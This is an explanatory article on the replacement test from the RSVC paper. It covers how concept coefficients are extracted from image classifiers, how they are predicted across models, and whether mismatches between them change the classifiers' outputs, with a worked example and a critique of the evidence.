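# Replacement tests: do differences in concept coefficients between two models predict differences in behaviour?

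## What are concept coefficients, and how are two models compared by them?

A replacement test is an experiment to find out whether an internal difference between two neural networks affects what one of them outputs. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) introduced the test in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (RSVC) as a check on the paper's method, also called RSVC, for comparing two image classifiers one visual concept at a time.

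Such a check is needed because two classifiers can differ internally without deciding differently. DINO and MAE, two of the bird classifiers in that paper, are both vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small tiles. They are the same size, finished their training on the same bird photographs, and are about equally accurate. They differ in the earlier phase of training, when each learned from images by a different method that needs no labels. Kondapaneni and colleagues found a distinct signal in DINO for the tail of a blue jay and no good counterpart in MAE. That finding alone doesn't show whether the difference affects DINO's outputs. Some internal differences must have no effect, and the problem is to tell which.

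*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes functional from representational similarity. Functional similarity is how closely two models' class scores, or the classes they choose, agree on the same inputs. Representational similarity is how closely their intermediate layers agree on those inputs. If the outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer causes the whole difference. Similar outputs imply nothing about the representations, and Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general expect measures of the two kinds to correlate.

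In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two networks can have the same outputs but different hidden vectors, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. An input x passes through one weight matrix F and then another, G, so the output is GFx. If F is replaced by QF and G by GQ⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the Qs cancel and the output stays the same for every input. But the hidden vector changes from Fx to QFx, which may look nothing like it. Q can vary so much that they could pick a solution whose hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant. This freedom shrinks if the network also has to withstand noise in its weights, because the hidden vectors then have to follow the structure of the task. The hidden vectors of trained networks may therefore be less arbitrary than the algebra allows.

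*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It defines two representations as functionally similar when both contain the same information about the task, so that a perfect readout could get the same answers from either. Actual readouts can still give different answers, so the theorem does not guarantee similarity in the outputs that real networks produce, which are what a replacement test compares.

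### From activations to concept coefficients

A network processes its input in stages called layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In DINO, the activation just before the final classification has 768 numbers. The part of the network after the chosen layer, called the head, turns the activation into a score for each class. RSVC makes its detailed comparisons at the penultimate layer, so those 768 numbers already contain all the information about the picture that the head will use.

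Read one by one, the numbers tell a person very little. RSVC therefore rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. Stack the activations for n inputs as the rows of a matrix A, and approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ UW

| Matrix | Shape | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n × d | the activation for one input | one neuron's values over all inputs |
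| U | n × k | the k concept coefficients for one input | one concept's coefficients over all inputs |
| W | k × d | one concept, as a direction in activation space | one neuron's share in each concept |

Here d is the length of an activation (768 for DINO) and k is the number of concepts. Each row of W is a concept, and each entry of U is a concept coefficient, which measures how strongly one concept is present in the activation for one input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of a blue jay photograph has a coefficient of 3 for the tail concept, 0.5 for a sky concept and zero for the rest. Its activation is then roughly three times the tail row of W plus half the sky row. The tail column of U holds the tail concept's coefficients for all inputs, and RSVC compares such columns between models.

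A person, not the mathematics, supplies the label "tail" after looking at the inputs with the highest coefficients in that column and seeing tails.

Many choices of U and W give a good enough approximation, so a method has to add constraints. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several earlier ways of extracting concepts are this same factorisation under different constraints. K-means clustering allows each input exactly one concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to each other and allows negative coefficients. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative entries in both U and W. RSVC uses the NMF method from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), which favours NMF mostly because its results are easier to read. Without negative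 entries, concepts can only add up, so an input might be described as some tail plus some sky, whereas PCA might describe the same input as a lot of bird minus some branch.

NMF seems only slightly less accurate than PCA. On the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 for NMF and 0.54 for PCA, where zero would be perfect. NMF's concepts were also much more stable when extracted from different subsets of the data (0.14 against 0.38 for PCA, on a score where lower is better). Still, both errors are large, so much of the activation falls outside the concepts, and comparing models concept by concept cannot detect differences there.

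RSVC extracts a separate set of concepts for each class and each model. For the blue jay class, it samples 100 images that the model classifies as blue jays, correctly or not, so that the concepts also reflect the model's mistakes. It resizes each image to 224 × 224 pixels and cuts out 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 × 64 pixels, because a patch is more likely than a whole image to show a single thing. It then enlarges each patch to full input size and runs it through the network. The models were trained on random crops, so the patches should resemble their training inputs. This gives 1,600 activations per model.

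For ResNets, RSVC averages the activation over all positions in the image. NMF applies directly because the network sets negative values to zero, so the activations are never negative. For vision transformers such as DINO, RSVC takes the activation of the class token, an extra element of the sequence that gathers information for the classification. These activations can be positive or negative, which plain NMF cannot handle, so RSVC uses semi-NMF, which keeps U non-negative but lets W take any sign. This makes the additive reading a little weaker, since two concepts with positive coefficients can partly cancel in some neurons.

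Kondapaneni and colleagues set k to 10 for every class, as a compromise between reconstruction error and computing time. This choice affects how different two models appear. When they raised k, the reconstruction improved, but the number of concepts on which the two models differed rose disproportionately.

Correlating the two models' coefficients requires identical inputs, but DINO and MAE classify slightly different sets of photographs as blue jays. RSVC therefore pools the two image sets and runs all the patches through both models. It keeps each model's W fixed and solves for new coefficients by non-negative least squares. For model 1, it finds the matrix U₁ with no negative entries that minimises ‖A₁ − U₁W₁‖². The entries of U₁ are called the "real" coefficients only because they come from the model's own activations.

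### Predicting one model's coefficients from the other's activations

Let DINO (index 1) be the target model, whose concepts are being examined, and let MAE (index 2) be the source model. One way to look for DINO's tail concept in MAE is to correlate the tail column of U₁ with every column of U₂ and keep the best match. RSVC offers this as a quick way to scan many layers, but it can miss shared information because two decompositions can divide the same information differently. If MAE's decomposition combined tail and wing into one concept, no column of U₂ would match DINO's tail column well, even though the information was there.

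For the careful comparison RSVC therefore sets the source model's concepts aside and returns to its raw activations. It fits a linear regression that maps A₂ to U₁:

U(2→1) = A₂B, where B minimises (1/n) Σ (A₂B − U₁)² + λ‖B‖₁

B is a matrix of regression weights with one column per concept. The tail column of B picks out a weighted sum of MAE's activation values that rises and falls, as nearly as possible, with DINO's tail coefficient. The entries of U(2→1) are the cross-model predictions. (A figure caption in the paper gives U₂ as the matrix to which A₂ is mapped. That is a slip, as the paper's own equations show.)

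The last term, the l1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Kondapaneni and colleagues set λ to 0.1. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, so each prediction depends on few neurons. Some restraint like this is necessary because the regression has only 80 patches to learn from for some classes, and 768 free weights can fit 80 numbers perfectly without learning anything general. As a further guard against overfitting, RSVC fits five regressions on different parts of the data, averages their weights, and tests the result on images from the validation or test split. A larger λ also lowers the similarity scores, so the scores depend on the regression settings as well as the models.

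Concept similarity is the Pearson correlation, over these held-out patches, between a concept's column in U(2→1) and the same column in U₁. A value of 1 means the predicted and real coefficients have an exact increasing linear relationship, and a value near 0 means they have almost no linear relationship. Kondapaneni and colleagues adapted the idea in part from Brain-Score, a benchmark that fits linear maps from network activations to recordings from animal brains and scores them by correlation. For the blue jay tail, the regression from MAE predicted coefficients that were too low on patches with tails and too high on patches that seemed to have nothing in common.

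Correlation ignores scale, so a prediction that was always half the real coefficient would still score 1. This is reasonable for comparing concepts because the scale of a coefficient is arbitrary. Doubling a column of U and halving the matching row of W leaves the product UW unchanged.

The concept similarity score should not be expected to reach 1, even when a model's coefficients are predicted from its own activations. RSVC measures this same-model score as a baseline by running the same regression from the target model's activations, A₁, to its coefficients, U₁, which gives the predictions U(1→1). Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute the imperfect baseline to the reconstruction error of the decomposition, but that is probably not the only cause. If coefficients could be negative, the least-squares solution for a fixed W would be an exact linear function of the activation, however poor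 the reconstruction, and a linear regression could in principle recover it. The ban on negative coefficients makes that function only piecewise linear, and the l1 penalty adds some error. Cross-model scores therefore need to be compared with the baseline. A cross-model score of 0.7 is well below a baseline of 0.95 but close to a baseline of 0.75.

In the bird classifiers, the mean concept similarity between DINO and MAE was 0.80 in both directions. It was 0.89 between two versions of DINO that differed only in the random seed of their final training. Most of what the decomposition finds in one of these models can therefore be predicted fairly well from the other, though the tail concept is an exception.

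The score depends on the direction of prediction. Predicting from MAE to DINO tests DINO's concepts, while the reverse regression tests MAE's, and a good score in one direction does not guarantee a good score in the other. The score also depends on the kind of predictor. Almudévar and Ortega stress this point for similarity measures in general, since two representations can be distinct under a rigid predictor and identical under a more flexible one. A linear regression can undo a linear recoding like the matrix Q of Braun and colleagues, though only a regression without a penalty could do so fully, but it cannot undo a nonlinear recoding, so a low score need not mean that the source model lacks the concept.

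### How much a concept counts towards the decision

A concept can be prominent in the activations and still be irrelevant to the answer. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards, and for blue jays the sky is an obvious suspect. RSVC therefore also gives each concept an importance score, by a method called integrated gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, devised it to divide a network's output among its input features, such as pixels, and RSVC applies it to concept coefficients. Start with all coefficients at zero, raise them in step to their real values u, and add up along the way how strongly the class score responds to concept i:

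φᵢ(u) = uᵢ × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(αu) dα, where gᵢ(v) = ∂h(vW)/∂vᵢ

Here h is the head's score for the class and gᵢ is its sensitivity to the i-th coefficient. RSVC approximates the integral in 30 steps. The integral follows the whole path because a score can flatten out, so the sensitivity to the tail may be zero at the end point even though the tail accounted for most of the increase in the score. The importance scores of all ten concepts add up to h(uW) − h(0), the change in the class score between no concepts and all of them. If the head is a plain weighted sum, the sensitivity is constant, and a concept's importance is its coefficient times that sensitivity. The calculation always uses the reconstruction UW, so it divides up the reconstruction's score, which may differ slightly from the original activation's score.

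We can't tell from either number whether the mismatch over the blue jay's tail matters. Concept similarity is one figure for a whole column, and the largest errors behind a low value might be on patches where the tail has little effect on the score. Importance is computed only from DINO's real coefficients, so it doesn't measure how well MAE predicts them. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore replaced the real coefficients with the predicted ones and measured how much the output changed.

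## How does a replacement test work, step by step?

Kondapaneni and colleagues ran the test because a low concept similarity may come from patches where the concept hardly affects the decision. For the tail concept, these might be patches showing a wing or a branch.

The worry is realistic because RSVC fits its regression by minimising squared error. One large error counts for more than several small ones, so the fit tends to be best where the coefficients are largest. Two models can therefore agree on the patches that express a concept most strongly and have uncorrelated coefficients on the rest.

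Errors in small coefficients can still matter. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) trained a small convolutional network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s and compared an early version, which was 94% accurate, with the final one, which was 98% accurate. NMF found very similar concepts in both, and the differences were in small, noisy coefficients for digits that the early version was less certain about. A small error can change the answer on such inputs, so the size of a coefficient doesn't reliably indicate whether an error in it matters. Finding out requires running the wrong coefficients through the head and looking at the output.

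### The algorithm

The test needs DINO's real coefficients U₁, the cross-model predictions U(2→1), DINO's concepts W₁ and DINO's head h. For each concept i, RSVC carries out these steps:

1. Copy U₁, the whole table of real coefficients.
2. Overwrite column i of the copy with column i of U(2→1). The other nine columns keep their real values.
3. Multiply the copy by W₁, which gives a rebuilt activation for every input.
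4. Pass the rebuilt activations through h and record the logits.
5. For each input, record the class with the highest logit.

The test for the next concept starts from a fresh copy of U₁, so errors don't accumulate across concepts and each result reflects the replacement of only one concept. With ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, comparing two models in one direction takes 10,000 replacements.

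The test replaces real coefficients with predicted ones. The published algorithm does not do the reverse, which would start from predicted coefficients and restore a real one. For the tail concept, the result is what DINO's head would output if DINO's tail coefficients were only as good as a guess from MAE's activations. The test doesn't use MAE's own head, so the result contains no information about how MAE classifies a blue jay. To study MAE's outputs, one has to make MAE the target model and DINO the source.

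Each row of U₁ stands for a patch, so the class recorded in step 5 may differ from DINO's answer for the whole photograph.

The replacement depends on the scale of the predictions, unlike concept similarity. Predictions that were always 40% too low could change the class even if concept similarity were perfect. RSVC standardises each concept's coefficients to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before fitting the regression, so it converts the predictions back to the original units before using them as replacements.

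A linear regression can also return negative numbers, and the algorithm does not remove them. A replaced column may therefore contain negative values, which NMF cannot produce.

### Why replace a concept and not delete it?

Earlier methods also rebuilt activations from concepts and passed them through the original head, and *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) describes several of them. ICE, an older NMF-based method for finding concepts, includes a check that rebuilds the activations from all the concepts at once and counts how often the network still chooses the same class. CRAFT, from which RSVC takes its extraction method, includes a deletion test that sets one concept after another to zero, rebuilds the activation and measures the change in the class's logit.

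Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion unreliable because setting a coefficient to zero may not remove the concept completely and may disturb other concepts. The altered activation may also be unlike anything the network produces from a real image, and a highly nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on such activations.

A predicted coefficient is usually a milder change than a zero, because it is an estimate for that input. The objection still partly applies, because the replacement combines a tail coefficient predicted from MAE with nine real coefficients from DINO, and DINO might never produce that combination. This is probably a minor problem at the penultimate layer, where the head is little more than one weighted sum per class, which leaves little room for unexpected effects. It would be more serious at an earlier layer, where many nonlinear steps follow.

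### The baseline

After a replacement, the output changes for reasons unrelated to the source model, so comparing it with the untouched network's output does not isolate the source model's effect.

One of them is the reconstruction, because the product U₁W₁ differs from A₁ even before any replacement. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference alone changes the output of ResNet-34, a convolutional image classifier. They took images that the network classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from 25 concepts with CRAFT's method and ran the head on the result. On ImageNet, the mean KL divergence from the original output was 0.240. For the class "train", only 40% of the images kept their correct label.

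A closer reconstruction did not guarantee a smaller change in the model's output. ICE had a lower squared reconstruction error than CRAFT on the same images (0.296 against 0.451) but a higher KL divergence (0.359 against 0.240). Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the head's weights. A small activation error can change the logits a lot if it lies in a direction to which the head is sensitive, while a large error in another direction may not change them.

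RSVC uses only ten concepts, so its reconstructions may well be cruder, though the networks and inputs are different. Their quality also varies between models. Kondapaneni and colleagues report a last-layer reconstruction error of 191 for DINO and 656.5 for MAE. These figures depend partly on the scale of the activations, so they don't show that reconstruction changes MAE's outputs more than DINO's. But comparing results with the unmodified networks could make one model's concepts look more fragile simply because NMF fits that model less well.

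The regression itself also changes the output, because its predictions are imperfect even when they come from the same model's activations. In the ResNets, more important concepts tended to be easier to predict from the model's own activations, but some vision transformers had important concepts that were hard to predict even from their own activations. Replacing one of those concepts with its prediction could change the output a good deal, and a comparison with the untouched network would wrongly attribute that change to the source model.

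RSVC therefore repeats the loop with the same-model predictions U(1→1) in column i and compares the two sets of results. Both runs use the same W₁, the same head and the same nine columns of real coefficients. Both also fill column i by the same kind of regression, but one regression uses MAE's activations and the other uses DINO's. If the two regressions gave the same predictions on every patch, the outputs would be identical, however bad the reconstruction was.

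A drawback of this baseline is that both runs start from reconstructed activations, so the test measures changes in the head's output on the reconstruction. If the reconstruction has already changed the predicted class, as it did for most of the train images in *FACE*, the test examines a decision that the network did not make.

A difference between the two runs also doesn't show which prediction is more accurate. If the real coefficient is 1.0, the same-model prediction is 0.95 and the cross-model prediction is 1.05, both predictions are equally accurate, but the two outputs still differ a little. Determining whether the cross-model prediction is worse requires the concept similarity scores, so Kondapaneni and colleagues plot the measured changes in output against the change in correlation.

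### The three measures

RSVC compares the two runs at three points on the way from coefficients to decision.

**Mean l2 distance** is the straight-line distance between the two rebuilt activations for an input, averaged over inputs. Because the runs differ in only one coefficient, the distance for each input is the gap between the two predictions of that coefficient times the length of the concept's direction. The calculation doesn't use the head, so a large distance is not evidence that the output changed.

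**Mean KL divergence** compares the outputs. The logits first have to become probabilities, by the usual softmax formula, in which a class's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. If p and q are the two resulting distributions, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over all classes. The measure therefore also covers classes that neither run chooses. The raw numbers are hard to interpret, but Bhusal and colleagues cite a useful bound, Pinsker's inequality: the absolute changes in probability, added up over all classes, cannot exceed √(2KL). If the KL divergence is 0.02, for instance, the probabilities cannot have moved by more than 0.2 in total.

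**Match accuracy** is the share of inputs on which the two runs choose the same class. Despite its name, it does not depend on the true label, so if both runs call a blue jay a magpie, that counts as a match.

KL divergence and match accuracy can give different results. In *FACE*, the rebuilt activations for images of English springers, a breed of spaniel, were all still classified correctly, but the KL divergence from the original output was high. When two classes are almost tied, a tiny shift in probability can change the predicted label even though the KL divergence is low.

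### A worked example

For example, a target model might have three concepts and two classes, A and B. The concepts' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each unit of concept 1 adds 2 to the logit of class A, each unit of concept 2 adds 1 to the logit of class B, and each unit of concept 3 adds 0.1 to the logit of class A. For one input, the real coefficients are (1.0, 1.5, 1.0). Class A has a logit of 2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.1 and class B has a logit of 1.5, so the head's output is A.

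Now suppose the regression performs the same on concepts 1 and 3, with a same-model prediction of 0.95 and a cross-model prediction of 0.60 for each.

| Coefficients used | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 2.100 | 1.5 | 0.646 | A |
| Concept 1 from same-model prediction | 2.000 | 1.5 | 0.622 | A |
| Concept 1 from cross-model prediction | 1.300 | 1.5 | 0.450 | B |
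| Concept 3 from same-model prediction | 2.095 | 1.5 | 0.645 | A |
| Concept 3 from cross-model prediction | 2.060 | 1.5 | 0.636 | A |

The rebuilt activation moves by 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for concept 1 and by the same amount for concept 3. The outputs behave quite differently. For concept 1, the logit of class A falls by 0.7, the class changes from A to B, and the KL divergence is

0.622 × ln(0.622/0.450) + 0.378 × ln(0.378/0.550) ≈ 0.06

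For concept 3, the logit falls by only 0.035. The class stays the same and the KL divergence is about 0.0001, several hundred times smaller. (KL divergence generally depends on the order of the distributions, but here both orders give the same rounded values.) The prediction errors are identical, so the whole difference comes from the weights in the head.

Concept 2 shows that a real change in the output can leave match accuracy unchanged. Suppose its same-model prediction is 1.45 and its cross-model prediction is 1.10, which again moves the activation by 0.35. The logit of class B falls from 1.45 to 1.10, while that of class A stays at 2.1. The KL divergence is about 0.013, roughly a hundred times that for concept 3, but the predicted class can't change because the error only widens class A's lead.

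To see what the baseline does in the same example, suppose the regression predicts concept 1 poorly even from the target model's own activations, so the same-model prediction is 0.65 instead of 0.95. Class A then has a logit of 1.4, and the head already chooses B in the baseline run. The cross-model prediction of 0.60 also leads to B, so RSVC records a match and an activation distance of 0.05. This is fair because the source model's activations were almost as useful as the target model's own. If RSVC compared the cross-model prediction with the real coefficients instead, it would record a change of class and a distance of 0.40.

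These figures are for a single input, but RSVC averages over many. If concept 1 went wrong in this way on one patch in twenty, and the two predictions agreed on the other nineteen, the mean KL divergence would be about 0.003 and match accuracy would be 95%.

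## What did the test find in image classifiers?

Kondapaneni and colleagues ran the replacement test on four pairs of image classifiers. The worse the source model predicted an important concept's coefficients, the more the target model's output tended to change when the predicted coefficients replaced the real ones. For unimportant concepts, poor predictions made no visible difference. These results are trends in scatter plots, and the paper's text doesn't quantify them.

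### The four comparisons

Three of the pairs come from four networks that classify ImageNet photographs: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which have 18 and 50 layers, and ViT-S and ViT-L, a small and a large vision transformer. The fourth pair is DINO and MAE, which Kondapaneni and colleagues trained further on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs.

| Pair | Images | Accuracy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
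| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 70.6% and 79.8% | Depth |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | ImageNet | 81.3% and 85.8% | Size |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | ImageNet | 79.8% and 81.3% | Architecture and early training data |
| DINO and MAE | NABirds | 71.2% and 71.2% | Method of early training |

The two ResNets differ clearly in accuracy, as do the two ViTs, and Kondapaneni and colleagues took these gaps as a sign of substantial differences in representation. They chose the other two pairs, whose models perform about equally well, to find out whether differences in representation still make the models behave differently.

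ResNet-50 and ViT-S differ in training data as well as architecture. The names of the downloaded models suggest that both ViTs were first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, while the ResNets were trained only on the standard 1,000 classes. A concept that only ResNet-50 or only ViT-S has could therefore come from the model's architecture or from its training images.

All the replacement results come from the penultimate layer, with ten concepts per class. For each class, the regression was trained on 5 to 200 images from the classifier's training set, which gives 80 to 3,200 patches. The classes with only 80 patches probably show rare birds, since ImageNet has hundreds of training images for every class.

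### Similarity against importance

Before replacing anything, Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted concept similarity against concept importance for every concept of the target model. Most concepts were at least moderately predictable from the source model, and the densest parts of the plots tended to lie above a similarity of 0.6.

The ResNets had a longer tail of concepts with low similarity and low importance. Counting mismatched concepts would make the ResNets look very different from their partners, even though many of those concepts contribute little to any decision. Every pair except DINO and MAE also had several concepts with low or medium similarity and medium or high importance, and these are the ones that should matter in a replacement test.

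Kondapaneni and colleagues concluded from these plots that the differences between models come largely from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, which together change the models' behaviour a good deal. They also concluded that some models learn a few important concepts that are nearly unique to them.

The claim about medium concepts is plausible because there are many of them, but the replacement test doesn't establish it. The test replaces one concept at a time, so it never measures a joint effect, and single effects need not add up because errors can cancel or reinforce each other. In the worked example above, replacing concept 1 alone with its cross-model prediction lowers the logit of class A to 1.3 and changes the answer from A to B. Replacing concept 2 as well lowers the logit of class B to 1.1 and changes the answer back to A. Testing the claim would require replacing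 all the medium concepts of a class together and comparing the result with replacing only the few unique ones.

### How the outputs changed

For each concept, the replacement plots show the change in correlation on one axis and one of the three measures on the other, with importance as the colour. (The paper doesn't spell out the subtraction, but the change is presumably the gap between same-model and cross-model concept similarity, since the three measures compare the same two runs.)

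The distance between the rebuilt activations grew as similarity fell. Kondapaneni and colleagues expected this, and it is the least informative of the three results because the distance doesn't involve the head.

For sufficiently important concepts, the KL divergence rose as similarity fell. It stayed flat for unimportant concepts, even those the source model predicted badly. Kondapaneni and colleagues describe this as no effect on the logits, by which they probably mean an effect too small to see on the plot, as with concept 3 in the worked example. They don't give a threshold for "sufficiently" important, so readers can't use a new concept's importance score to tell which group it belongs to.

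The predicted class depended on both similarity and importance, and match accuracy fell as the prediction of a concept got worse. The caption of the main plot calls this a decrease in "model accuracy", which is misleading because match accuracy ignores the true label. Some of the drop could come from patches where the cross-model prediction led to the right answer and the same-model prediction led to a wrong one.

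The main plot covers ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and an appendix covers the other three pairs. The trends roughly held in all four pairs, but the plots for the ViTs had a different structure, which the text doesn't describe further.

These results partly address the worry that motivated the test, that low similarity might generally come only from patches where the concept hardly matters, because the KL divergence of important concepts rose as similarity fell. But the trend may have exceptions, so a low similarity score for one concept doesn't show that its mismatch affects the output.

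### DINO and MAE

DINO and MAE looked like the most similar pair on the plots of similarity against importance, but their outputs were unusually sensitive in the replacement test. On the plots, their concepts were relatively easy to predict from each other, and the pair lacked the group of important but poorly predicted concepts that the other three pairs had. In the replacement test, correlation dropped less than in the other pairs, but all three measures changed by amounts of the same order.

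Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINO and MAE are more sensitive to changes in a concept, but they warn that the cause is unclear. These models are the only pair that classifies birds and the only pair pretrained without labels, so either the dataset or the pretraining could be responsible.

The dataset may explain the greater sensitivity. Many bird species look alike, so the leading classes may often be nearly tied, and a small change in a logit then moves more probability from one class to another. The regression also had very few patches to learn from for some bird classes. But "more sensitive" may be the wrong description, because correlation ignores scale. A drop of 0.1 in correlation can go with a larger error in the coefficients for one pair of models than for another.

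A replacement test on ResNets trained on birds would help to separate the two explanations. If these networks also showed large output changes for small drops in similarity, the dataset would be the more likely cause. Kondapaneni and colleagues ran replacements on such networks in an experiment that added car photographs to the training data, but they used the KL divergences only to choose which concepts to display.

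The paper gives no separate replacement result for the blue jay's tail. The overall trend for DINO and MAE makes it quite possible that MAE's poor prediction would change DINO's output, but this also depends on how important the tail is to DINO, which the text doesn't quantify.

### Hands on a barbell and mixed fruit

Two of the poorly predicted concepts that Kondapaneni and colleagues examined come from comparing ResNet-50 and ViT-S, which are almost equally accurate. Each model has a concept that the other predicts badly.

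To interpret mismatches between predicted and real coefficients, they compared three collages of image patches. The first shows the patches with the highest real coefficients. The second shows patches where the cross-model prediction was furthest above the real coefficient, and the third shows patches where it was furthest below. Each collage uses at most one patch per photograph, and the second and third leave out the patches with the highest real coefficients. A mismatch may not show in the first collage, because the regression tends to fit the highest coefficients best.

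ResNet-50's barbell concept has its highest coefficients on patches of hands and arms lifting a barbell. The regression from ViT-S predicted coefficients that were too high for patches dominated by weight plates and other gym equipment, and too low for patches with hands, people and squat racks. Kondapaneni and colleagues take this to mean that ViT-S has no specific feature for hands lifting weights and that the regression used features for the equipment instead.

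The concept labelled "hands lifting a barbell" could instead be a person standing in a squat rack, or some mixture of the two. Many of the patches with the highest coefficients also contain the vertical supports of a squat rack, and squat racks appear again among the patches whose predictions were too low. Photographs of hands lifting a barbell without a rack, and of racks without hands, would distinguish these possibilities.

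The strawberry concept in ViT-S has its highest coefficients on pictures of strawberries with other fruit, such as grapes, blueberries and kiwi. The regression from ResNet-50 predicted values that were too high for close-ups of strawberries alone. It seems to have used features of ResNet-50 that indicate strawberries but don't distinguish a bowl of mixed fruit from a single berry. Kondapaneni and colleagues go further and suggest that ResNet-50 ignores mixed fruit entirely.

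The strawberry concept had one of the lowest similarities among concepts whose replacement caused a meaningful change in KL divergence. This is direct evidence that ViT-S's output depends on the part of the concept that ResNet-50 fails to predict, though the text doesn't give the size of the change. The barbell concept is an example of low similarity and high importance, but the text reports no replacement result for it.

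Neither case shows that one model is worse at recognising the class. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that there can be many correct ways to reach the same answer from an image. ResNet-50 may recognise strawberries well without a signal for mixed fruit. The test measures the output of ViT-S, so it can't show whether this is true.

To check their own reading of the collages, the researchers gave ChatGPT-4o the collage of highest real coefficients and the one of predictions that were too high, and asked it to describe both and judge whether they differed in meaning. Its descriptions broadly agreed with theirs for the barbell concept and five others, including the strawberry concept, and it judged the collages different in all six cases. This is weak confirmation, because the second collage is drawn from the patches where the prediction was most wrong, so some difference was likely anyway.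 Collages for concepts that the source model predicted well would have been a useful control, but the paper reports none.

### How strong is the evidence?

The text reports no fitted slope, effect size, confidence interval or significance test for any of the replacement results. It calls some differences "significant", such as the gap between same-model and cross-model similarity, without reporting a test. The evidence for the central finding is therefore a set of scatter plots and a description of their trends. That seems enough to support the direction of the effect in these models, since the same pattern appeared in four pairs. It doesn't show how well a drop in similarity predicts the change in output for a single concept, or how much of the scatter is explained by importance.

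Each ImageNet model has 10,000 concepts, but they are not independent observations, because the ten concepts of a class come from the same patches and feed into the same head. A significance test would give a more accurate margin of error if it resampled whole classes instead of individual concepts.

It is also unclear how much the replacement results depend on the settings. Kondapaneni and colleagues varied the l1 penalty and the number of concepts on the first 200 ImageNet classes, but they report only the effects on similarity and importance. They also fine-tuned DINO and MAE again with a different random seed and got the same mean similarity, but they report no replacement test for those models. In another experiment, they planted a pink square as a known difference between two networks, and again they report only similarity. A replacement test there could have helped validate the method,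 because they knew in advance which concept should matter to which network.

Repeating the work would take little compute. The full comparison of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took about 20 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and computing the importance scores took more than half of that time. But the code that Kondapaneni and colleagues published has scripts only for that comparison and the pink-square experiment. As of June 2026, scripts for the other comparisons were still on its to-do list.

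No independent group appears to have replicated the test by October 2026, although a repeat in an appendix or under another name would be easy to miss. Kondapaneni and colleagues used a different method in their May 2025 follow-up, *Representational Difference Explanations*. It looks for groups of images that are close together in one model and far apart in the other. They score the method by how often pairs of images in a group are closer in the first model than in the second, without using the models' outputs. They list as a limitation that linking differences in representation to differences in performance needs more work.

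*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterVenchA, a benchmark for scoring methods that match concepts across models. This benchmark is probably the most closely related later work. It uses interventions to test whether concepts learned from one set of representations still work in another. It doesn't test whether a drop in similarity predicts a change in output, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the RSVC result.

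Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish between translating one model's activations into the other's by way of concepts and matching the concepts themselves one to one. Methods that achieved one did not reliably achieve the other. The same distinction applies to concept similarity scores in RSVC. A high score shows that a regression can recover a concept from the source model's activations, but not that the source model has a matching concept of its own.

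They also checked their scores against human judgement, which RSVC did only informally. Participants saw the top images for a concept and picked which of two other sets of images came from the matching concept in a different model or type of data. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for concepts with good alignment scores as for concepts with poor ones, and the 95% credible interval excluded an odds ratio of 1 (no effect).

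## How much of the result follows from the arithmetic of the final layer?

Much of the pattern that Kondapaneni and colleagues found would appear in any network with a linear head, which only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. In the two ResNets, RSVC averages the last activation over the image, and the linear head turns that average into class scores with a single table of weights. This arithmetic is enough to show that larger errors in more important concepts tend to change the output more.

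### From an error in a coefficient to a change in the output

Kondapaneni and colleagues don't give the calculation, but it is short. Write the head as

z = aV + b

where a is the activation, V is the table of weights with one column per class, b is a list of constants and z is the list of logits. Let w be the direction of the replaced concept (its row of W). For one input, let δ be the cross-model prediction of the concept's coefficient minus the same-model prediction. The two runs of the test share everything else, so their rebuilt activations differ by δw.

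The head multiplies this difference by V, and the constants cancel:

difference in logits = δwV = δg, where g = wV

Each entry of the vector g is the amount that one unit of the concept adds to one class's logit, and g is the same for every input. An error of 0.35 in the tail coefficient therefore changes the logits equally whether a patch shows a tail or a branch. This narrows the worry that motivated the test, because patches differ only in how much a given change in the logits affects the probabilities and the chosen class.

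For the probabilities, let p be the softmax output of the same-model run. The KL divergence is then exactly

KL = ln(Σ p e^(δg)) − δ Σ pg

with both sums running over the classes. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, give a general formula for the divergence between two softmax outputs of a linear head, and this is the special case in which the activation moves along one concept's direction. For small errors it simplifies to

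KL ≈ ½δ² × (Σ pg² − (Σ pg)²)

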